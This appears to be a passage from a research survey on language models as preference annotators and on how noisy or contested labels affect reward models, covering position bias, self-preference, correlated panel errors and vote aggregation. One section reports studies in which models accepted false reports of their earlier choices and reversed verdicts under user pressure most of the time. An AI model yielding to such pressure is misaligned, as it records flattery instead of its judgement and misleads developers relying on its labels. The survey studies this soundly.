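The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in large preference datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and calculates it again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data. The model passes if, in at least 95% of them, alpha falls by less than

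$$0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

In MultiPref, human labels had an alpha of 0.28, and the allowed fall is about 0.07. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised the average alpha to 0.33, but using Llama 3.1 8B's lowered it to 0.12, more than twice the allowed fall.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs with the default prompt. With the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95, but this figure is probably too high because a borderline model gets several chances to pass. Results depended heavily on the task. Every text model passed at reading star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on more datasets than any other model, but adding its labels on persuasion lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

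One dataset of image labels also had known answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person on it, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when answers are clear, but preference data have no known answers to check against.

Passing the test is meaningless when human agreement is very low. If people agree barely more than chance, replacing one of them with a model does little harm, and in simulations even random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets comparing generated images, videos or speech fell below that level. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with people.

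### Can models reproduce a range of opinions?

A model scores higher on both tests when it agrees with most people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model gets the best possible score on their measure by always predicting the majority label. Such a model would be useful to a developer who wants one target per item, but its labels would leave out every minority view.

Models may also disagree with each other less than people do. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, three models rated 300 items with an alpha of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for three people. Some of the human disagreement was probably error, so less disagreement could make the average rating more reliable. But a developer could not use the models' disagreement to estimate how much people disagree. The gap was much smaller in *Framing the Narrative*, with average correlations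 of 0.79 between models and 0.77 between people.

Omar and colleagues tested whether models agree with particular groups as well as with the whole population, using safety labels from the DICES dataset. Four models passed when the test drew labels from all 123 annotators. They then ran the test separately in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups.

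This is weak evidence that these models misrepresent Latinx annotators. All the failures were narrow, and a model that must pass 13 tests has many chances to fail one by accident. The Latinx annotators also agreed with one another more than any other group did, so the test allowed the models the least disagreement with them. Still, the overall test did not reveal this possible problem, so a developer who cares about particular groups needs enough annotators from each to test them separately.

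Imitating one person's judgements is even harder. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose "neutral". Four language models then predicted each person's choices on new pairs after seeing one to eight of that person's earlier choices. In some conditions, the models also saw the person's spoken explanations, recorded afterwards, or a log of how the person had used the interface.

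With models from 2024 and 2025, the best set-up was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of model with no information about the annotator. Explanations helped most, while the interface logs often reduced accuracy. The 9.9-point gain probably overstates the typical benefit, because it is the best result from many combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, each tested with a single random selection of examples.

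Some people were much harder to imitate than others, but those who were hard to imitate on helpfulness were not consistently hard to imitate on harmlessness. How often a person chose "neutral" and how far their choices were from the consensus both predicted how hard they were to imitate. People far from the consensus are probably harder to imitate. If so, simulation will work worst for the people whom a majority label already represents worst.

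Human inconsistency also limits how accurate a simulation can be. He and colleagues did not report how often annotators would repeat their own choices. If annotators repeated their choices only 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and their preferences were equally strong on every pair, even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right only about 80% of the time.

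## What systematic errors do language models make as annotators?

Recent language models typically change their verdict on about one pair in ten when researchers swap the order of the two responses, and more often when the responses are close in quality. Their scores also vary from run to run, and they score a piece of work higher when it is labelled as their own. Models may also favour their own writing, but raw figures are weak evidence of this because good models also write good responses. A panel of models removes fewer errors than its size suggests because its members tend to make the same mistakes.

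### The order of the responses

Researchers measure position bias by showing a model the same pair of responses in both orders and counting how often its verdict reverses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models in March and April and measured reversals for 16 of them. The median rate was 9% on the open-ended conversations in MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose harder questions have correct answers. Earlier studies they cite found rates of 25% to 50%. The lower rates suggest progress, but the earlier studies used different models and tasks. Norman and colleagues also switched off reasoning in seven models that normally reason before answering, which may have changed the results.

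They also report how far one position's share of wins departs from a half, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Each position gets one win if the verdict on a pair stays the same when the order is swapped, and one position gets both wins if the verdict reverses. If Qwen called no ties, 0.192 means at least 38% of its verdicts reversed. A figure near zero is harder to interpret, because it can come from few reversals or from many that cancel out.

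A model can also look unbiased on one task and strongly biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. But on a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs for which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had just 142 such pairs, and its choices were less one-sided.

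Even the position a model favours can change. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. Human judgements of the same texts showed which pairs were close and which were far apart. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for passages and the second is for essays.

| Model | Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | Same verdict in both orders, most distant quarter | Reversals that favoured the first text |
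|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% / 74% | 90% / 85% | 61% / 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% / 62% | 96% / 84% | 97% / 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% / 65% | 92% / 94% | 89% / 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% / 77% | 97% / 94% | 89% / 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% / 19% | 46% / 53% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% / 78% | 96% / 95% | 99% / 86% |

When swapping the order of two texts reversed GPT-5.4 mini's verdict, the model almost always favoured the first text if they were passages and the second if they were essays. A developer therefore cannot measure the direction of this bias once and correct for it everywhere.

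Every model was less consistent on close pairs, and Brocai and Becker argue that reversals there do little harm. In the Bradley-Terry model, where $\Delta$ is the gap between two scores, the two possible verdicts differ in log-probability by

$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

When two items have nearly equal scores, either verdict fits the scores about equally well, so a reversal is much weaker evidence of a mistake than it is on a distant pair. For example, Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on passages when the order was swapped, while GPT-5.4 nano kept 78%. Yet the rankings built from both orders correlated with the human ranking at 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs but at only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

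This is a good argument when the goal is to rank texts and the model judges each pair in both orders, but it is weaker for preference data. Developers usually sample both responses from the same model, so many pairs are close in quality, and a developer who shows each pair only once may record the effect of the order as a preference. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one source of responses, but the individual labels remain unreliable.

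Randomness in how a model picks its words does not seem to cause its unstable judgments. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models were on individual pairs at five settings of temperature, which controls this randomness. Instability was 0.12 to 0.16 on easy items and 0.38 to 0.42 on hard ones, and barely changed with temperature.

### What a recorded tie hides

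Many researchers, including Bansal and colleagues, record a tie when a model's choice reverses after the two responses are swapped. This stops the order from deciding the winner, but it also discards any preference the model had. Suppose a model picks response A 95% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. On average it favours A, at 67.5%, but it will pick different winners in the two orders 59% of the time. In those cases the dataset will show a tie, just as it would for a model that had no preference and always picked the first response.

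Asking in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ can discard a large part of a dataset. When *WARP* (2026) used this rule to compare generated answers, Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek v3.2 produced ties in 46% to 71% of comparisons. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better, *Judging the Judges* found that the rule lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points because it discarded correct verdicts. This would not matter to a developer who has enough data to drop the tied pairs and keep the rest, which are more likely to be right.

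Instructions meant to remove a bias can also make models miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added citations and source labels to answers without changing their substance. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations and labels 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Telling the models to ignore citations reduced this preference. A tie was the correct judgment when only the citations differed, but stricter versions of the instruction also produced ties when the plain answer had more complete reasoning. Two annotators had both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

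Padding an answer without adding sources had less effect than adding citations, so extra length did not explain the appeal of citations. Norman and colleagues also found almost no relationship between length and verdicts, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 models. They used a single prompt and a simple measure of length, so other prompts might reveal a bias.

### Repeated ratings

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 open models to rate each response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score even for the most consistent models, and more than half did for the least consistent.

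Those figures depend on the temperature, which Girrbach and colleagues set at 0.7. A developer who sets it to zero will see less variation. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, setting the temperature to 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. But a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Norman and colleagues used zero throughout, and average reliability between runs was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where 1 means perfect repeatability.

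Some models also do not allow a temperature of zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had four OpenAI models each grade 23 students' programming homework five times. The GPT-5 models in the study required a temperature of at least 1, and GPT-5 mini's total score for the same student varied by up to 6.5 points. GPT-4.1 ran at zero and its scores varied less, though it differs from the GPT-5 models in other ways too.

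Repeatable scores can still be wrong, as Tiwari found with older models. In the essay audit, nine of 12 models gave acceptably reliable scores with a single rating, but they were too strict or too lenient, and changing the temperature had little effect on this. In Norman and colleagues' study of pairwise choices, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias.

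Girrbach and colleagues found that ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B's scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for responses that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of another. When most scores fall in such a narrow range, ties are common and small random changes matter more.

A longer rating scale reduces ties somewhat. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored GPT-4's preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, gave both responses the same score in 42.5% and favoured the other in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, those shares were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The ten-point scale removed about a third of the ties, and nearly three quarters of the preferences that replaced them agreed with GPT-4.

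### Does a model favour its own writing?

A model that picks its own response in 60% of comparisons may be biased, or it may have written the better response 60% of the time. Distinguishing these explanations requires a measure of response quality other than the raw win rate.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used other models' verdicts as that measure. The judges and response writers came from four families of older open models, and no model judged its own text. The raw preference in the table is the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the other three. The corrected preference compares how strongly different judges supported the same family's responses. The raw figures for Llama and Gemma were calculated for this report from the published results.

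| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Raw preference, points | Corrected preference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. The raw figures make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge fair, but they mostly measured quality, because Qwen's responses were popular with every judge and Yi's were unpopular.

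These judges also had severe position bias, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. Awuni and colleagues counted reversals as ties, which may hide some favouritism. The average preference for the judge's own family was 6.7 points across all pairs, but 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent verdict. The researchers do not treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and some judges contributed many more of them than others.

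Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This correlation doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference, since people might also consider some of the more predictable text better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to measure quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated one another's answers on qualities such as completeness and conciseness, and three trained people scored each answer. In simplified form, the researchers modelled the score that judge $j$ gives an answer as

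$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error},$$

where $S$ is the average human score and each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is not. The term $\delta_j$ allows for a lenient or strict judge, and $\beta_j$ for how closely its scores follow the human ones. Self-preference is $\gamma_j$, the extra credit a judge gives its own answer when people consider two answers equally good. If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and $\delta_j$ is zero, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's 0.40, even though people gave both 0.5.

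GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. These results depend on how well the human scores measure quality, and the raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28. If the human scores miss some of a strong model's quality, the equation will count what they missed as self-preference. The same error could make a weak model look self-critical. This might explain some of the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but it fits GPT-3.5 Turbo less well because it is an older and weaker model.

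A model that answers a difficult question incorrectly may also be unable to recognize the error, so it may prefer that answer even without a bias toward its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more a model favors its own inferior answer than an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no overall self-preference in more recent models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. After the researchers adjusted for each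 model's strictness and the quality of the selections, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average difference was 0.003 points.

Models may still favour their own responses in ordinary labelling. The task removed each model's writing style, which may be what makes its own responses familiar. Individual models also varied considerably around the average, so some may have favoured their own selections while others disfavoured theirs.

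### Giving way to a suggestion

Wu secretly swapped people's choices and ran a similar test on language models. Each model chose between two responses from Anthropic's data, usually with an explanation, and then received a calm message congratulating it on preferring the other response. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

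Models corrected a false report more easily when their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false reports rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted significantly more of them. Wu concludes that some models had simply matched the report against their earlier text. But six models detected nearly every false report with or without an explanation.

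The models gave in much more often when the user correctly reported the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B from this figure because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false report.

Changing a verdict in this situation can be reasonable, because the user's opinion is some evidence about which response is better, and people often disagree about pairs in this dataset. But a model that changes its verdict nine times out of ten is mostly recording the user's preference. As with the human swaps, the result matters less for ordinary labelling, where nobody challenges the first answer. But it could matter if the prompt reveals which response the developer prefers.

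Besides the two excluded models, Wu tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Large and Mistral Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 72B, and Qwen3-32B and 235B. None of these models was released in 2026, so the 91.4% figure may not hold for the models developers use now.

Chae and colleagues tested newer models for a milder form of suggestion. They showed each model a selection of story ingredients labelled either "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. A developer can avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the prompt, but a model might still recognise its own writing style.

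### Why panels repeat the same mistakes

A majority vote cannot remove errors that annotators share, whether they are models or people. Suppose three models are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same items, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and all three models will agree on each wrong label.

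Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels are from independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. For a panel of $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes with the same information is

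$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The result was similar on two other language tasks and on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

Some correlation is inevitable, because every judge finds some items hard. Some of the apparent errors may also be reasonable readings of sentences on which the 100 people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli also simulated a panel of independent models that found the same items difficult. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

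Using models from different companies did not prevent correlated errors. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, while independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that the majority vote was wrong 19% to 37% of the time on five benchmarks. The error rates were highest for comparisons of responses, where some supposed errors may be differences of opinion. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, a panel of 17 models was still wrong 23% of the time.

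The choice of panel members can also decide the winner. Awuni and colleagues found that including a judge from the same family as one of the models that wrote the responses changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

One well-chosen model can do better than the whole panel. In Kohli's study, the best single model scored 95.5% on RewardBench and the panel scored 92.7%. They were almost equal on the first language task, and the single model scored 2.5 and 6.5 points higher on the other two. However, Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best model, and a developer labelling open-ended responses does not have them.

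## What does contested feedback do to a reward model?

The effect depends on why people contest the labels. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, but the better response usually still scores higher. A bias that most annotators share can make the worse response score higher. When people want different things, the reward model learns a compromise that doesn't show their disagreement. Training a language model on the scores can then greatly amplify a slight bias.

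### Mistakes, biases and divided opinions

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Now suppose a random error reverses each label with probability $e$. If $p$ is the original chance of a label favouring A, the new chance is

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e.$$

With $e = 0.2$, the 0.90 becomes 0.74 and the score gap falls to 1.05. A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%, but each label carries less information. When two responses are close, the errors reduce the preference for A to 60% of its size, so the developer needs about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels to measure it equally well.

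Smaller gaps do not necessarily harm the trained language model. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$ on drifting from the starting model, so the developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$. The correction is only approximate, because random errors compress large gaps more than small ones. At $e = 0.2$, a gap of 1 shrinks to 57% of its size and a gap of 4 shrinks to 33%, so an outstanding response scores only a little higher than a good one.

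A bias that annotators share can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose annotators who ignored tone would choose A over B 60% of the time, a reward gap of 0.41, but B sounds more confident and everyone unconsciously gives it an extra point. The gap becomes −0.59, annotators choose A only 36% of the time, and a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will prefer B.

As in the goldfish example, the fitted scores don't show whether annotators disagree with each other. If A wins 60% of comparisons with B, its score is 0.41 higher whether every annotator chooses A 60% of the time or 60% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B.

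### How much random error can a reward model absorb?

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed randomly chosen labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The paper concludes that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

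That conclusion is too generous, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of it leaves 66.5%, a modest loss. Keeping 79% leaves about 55%, which removes almost three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. But only one of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept as little as 79%, and the others kept about 85% or more.

As Shen and colleagues added errors, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing, as the formula implies. This could make the predictions more realistic. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were wrong, which suggests the original models were overconfident.

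*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline under random errors, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and HelpSteer2. Systematically shifting the graded labels did much less harm. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. This was presumably because the shift did not depend on what the responses said, so it gave the model no misleading feature to learn.

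Wu reversed labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed at first. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

Wu considers this shrinkage a hidden loss of signal, because a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss it. But the formula predicts much of it. Random errors should halve a very small gap when 25% of labels are wrong, and a gap of 2.2 when 19% are wrong. DeBERTa's gaps shrank somewhat faster than this and Gemma's more slowly. A reward model should also produce smaller gaps when labels are less reliable, so the shrinkage does not show that the model ranks responses badly.

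The changes in how the model ranked individual pairs are better evidence of harm. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently. Accuracy barely changed because almost as many rankings went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some rankings of close pairs would probably also have changed if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels in a different order.

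Wu also tested the effect on best-of-n selection. For each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked from up to 64 responses, and the model trained on the original labels scored the choice. The gain over a random response fell from 0.335 points with no reversed labels to about zero with 50% reversed, as it had to, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they chose from more responses. This would happen with any scorer, because adding candidates can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a rising reward score is not evidence that the labels were good.

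The reference model in these experiments was itself trained on noisy labels. Wu's results therefore show how far each corrupted model departed from one trained on Anthropic's original labels, which may already have favoured some poor responses.

Nobody knows how many of those labels were wrong. Wu infers an error rate of 10% to 15% from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. That seems too low if errors alone caused the disagreement. Two groups that each made independent errors at that rate would agree 75% to 82% of the time. Agreement of only 63% would require an error rate of about 25% in both groups, or 37% among the crowd workers if the researchers were always right.

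Other estimates are no lower, though they may count some differences in taste as errors. The ten reward models trained by Wang and colleagues contradicted about 25% of the labels, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the error rate at 39%.

### When errors cluster on particular pairs

Labelling error rates vary between pairs, as *CleanRM* (2026) argues, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* predicts more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uneven errors can distort the relative sizes of score gaps even when the majority label for every pair is correct. For example, if people prefer A to B 90% of the time but 30% of the labels are wrong, A wins only 66% of them. A response that people prefer 70% of the time in another pair, with no labelling errors, would then appear to have the larger lead.

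In one of CleanRM's examples, annotators who value emotional validation choose a response that the paper treats as worse. The paper counts this as noise, but it could equally be a difference of opinion.

Wu tested uneven errors by reversing 30% of labels in three ways. DeBERTa's ranking changed on 40% of the test pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest score margins, 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest margins, and 20% when they were chosen at random. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do the most damage, which would be worrying because annotators are least consistent on those pairs.

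This result is surprising because a wrong label affects the loss more when the pair is obvious than when it is close. One possible explanation is that the smallest margins include negative ones, where the uncorrupted model preferred the response the annotator rejected. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels of that kind, which made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a summarisation dataset, and reports that language models trained on the reversed labels performed better. Wu's finding therefore needs replication before developers use it to decide which labels to check.

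Training on separate parts of a dataset gives some idea of what close pairs contribute. Wang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's pairs by how strongly their ten reward models supported the label, divided them into tenths and trained a new model on each. The two tenths with the least support made the model worse at predicting held-out labels, and the next two left it at about 50% accuracy. The other six helped, but the tenth with the strongest support did not help the most. Wang and colleagues suggest that very clear pairs may teach a model simple patterns that do not generalise.

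Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used human agreement to select pairs instead. They took comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project that more than one person had judged and made four training sets of 2,000: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

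The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels predicted held-out choices most accurately, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs did worst. The poor result is unsurprising, since the lowest-agreement set included a pair on which 22 people split evenly. The highest-agreement pairs did not produce the best model either, which is a more useful result. People often agree because one summary is obviously worse, and a model trained only on such pairs has little chance to learn finer distinctions.

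The table shows how closely each model's scores matched expert judgements of news summaries, measured by rank correlation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

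Training on pairs with a range of agreement levels worked best for coherence and relevance, but much worse than training on high-agreement pairs for factual consistency. The random sample did reasonably well on everything. Gooding and Mansoor recommend including varied agreement levels, but they tested only one task with small training sets, so it is safer to conclude that keeping only the least contested pairs has no clear advantage over random selection.

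### What a single score leaves out

Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of people value A at 6 out of 10 and B at 5, while the other 40% value A at 1 and B at 9. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher, even though the average value is 4.0 for A and 6.6 for B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that comparisons cannot in general reveal which response has the higher average value, even with unlimited labels. The 40% who prefer B would give the same answers whether they preferred it slightly or strongly. A model trained on ratings by least squares would recover the averages if people reported their values honestly and used the scale in the same way. The average may not be the right goal, however, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering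 to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that advises university applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF would train the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users would benefit a little, but some students would miss information they need to afford university.

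Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, and so are momentary errors and the annotator's interpretation of the instructions.

Developers can also create hidden context by combining datasets. Annotators labelled one part of Anthropic's data for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both gets no information about which criterion each annotator used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect using jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

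| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored a harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. It was still much safer than the model trained only on helpfulness and much more useful than the one trained only on harmlessness. This kind of hidden context is easier to remove than most, because the developer knows which question each annotator answered.

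When people have different preferences, the Bradley-Terry model combines them by a rule from voting theory called the Borda count. For response $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, the count is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

the average chance that someone prefers $a$ to another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Random errors at a uniform rate change every count by the formula given earlier, so they preserve this order.

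The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins, and its average over the other two responses.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
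| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda-like rules. Yet B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The result's dependence on C, which nobody ranks first, is more troubling. If the developer had never collected comparisons with C, A would have scored highest. The choice of responses to compare therefore affects which one the reward model scores highest.

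Annotators could also exploit this rule. If the three people who prefer A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Paid annotators rarely know enough about the other labels to do this, but a coordinated group of users might.

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's choices. Suppose three annotators have these preferences:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
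|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three annotators has a clear and consistent ranking, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can match these majorities, because they would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, although one response in each pair wins 67% of the time.

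Many datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, so this cycle cannot appear within a single prompt. It could still arise across prompts, for example if annotators disagree in this way about brief, detailed and friendly answers. Because the reward model learns from all the prompts together, it would then have to give each style some average value.

### Are reward models less confident when people disagree?

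A reward model could in principle learn to give similar scores to two responses when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label. For each held-out pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to its preferred response.

| How people judged the pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
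|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

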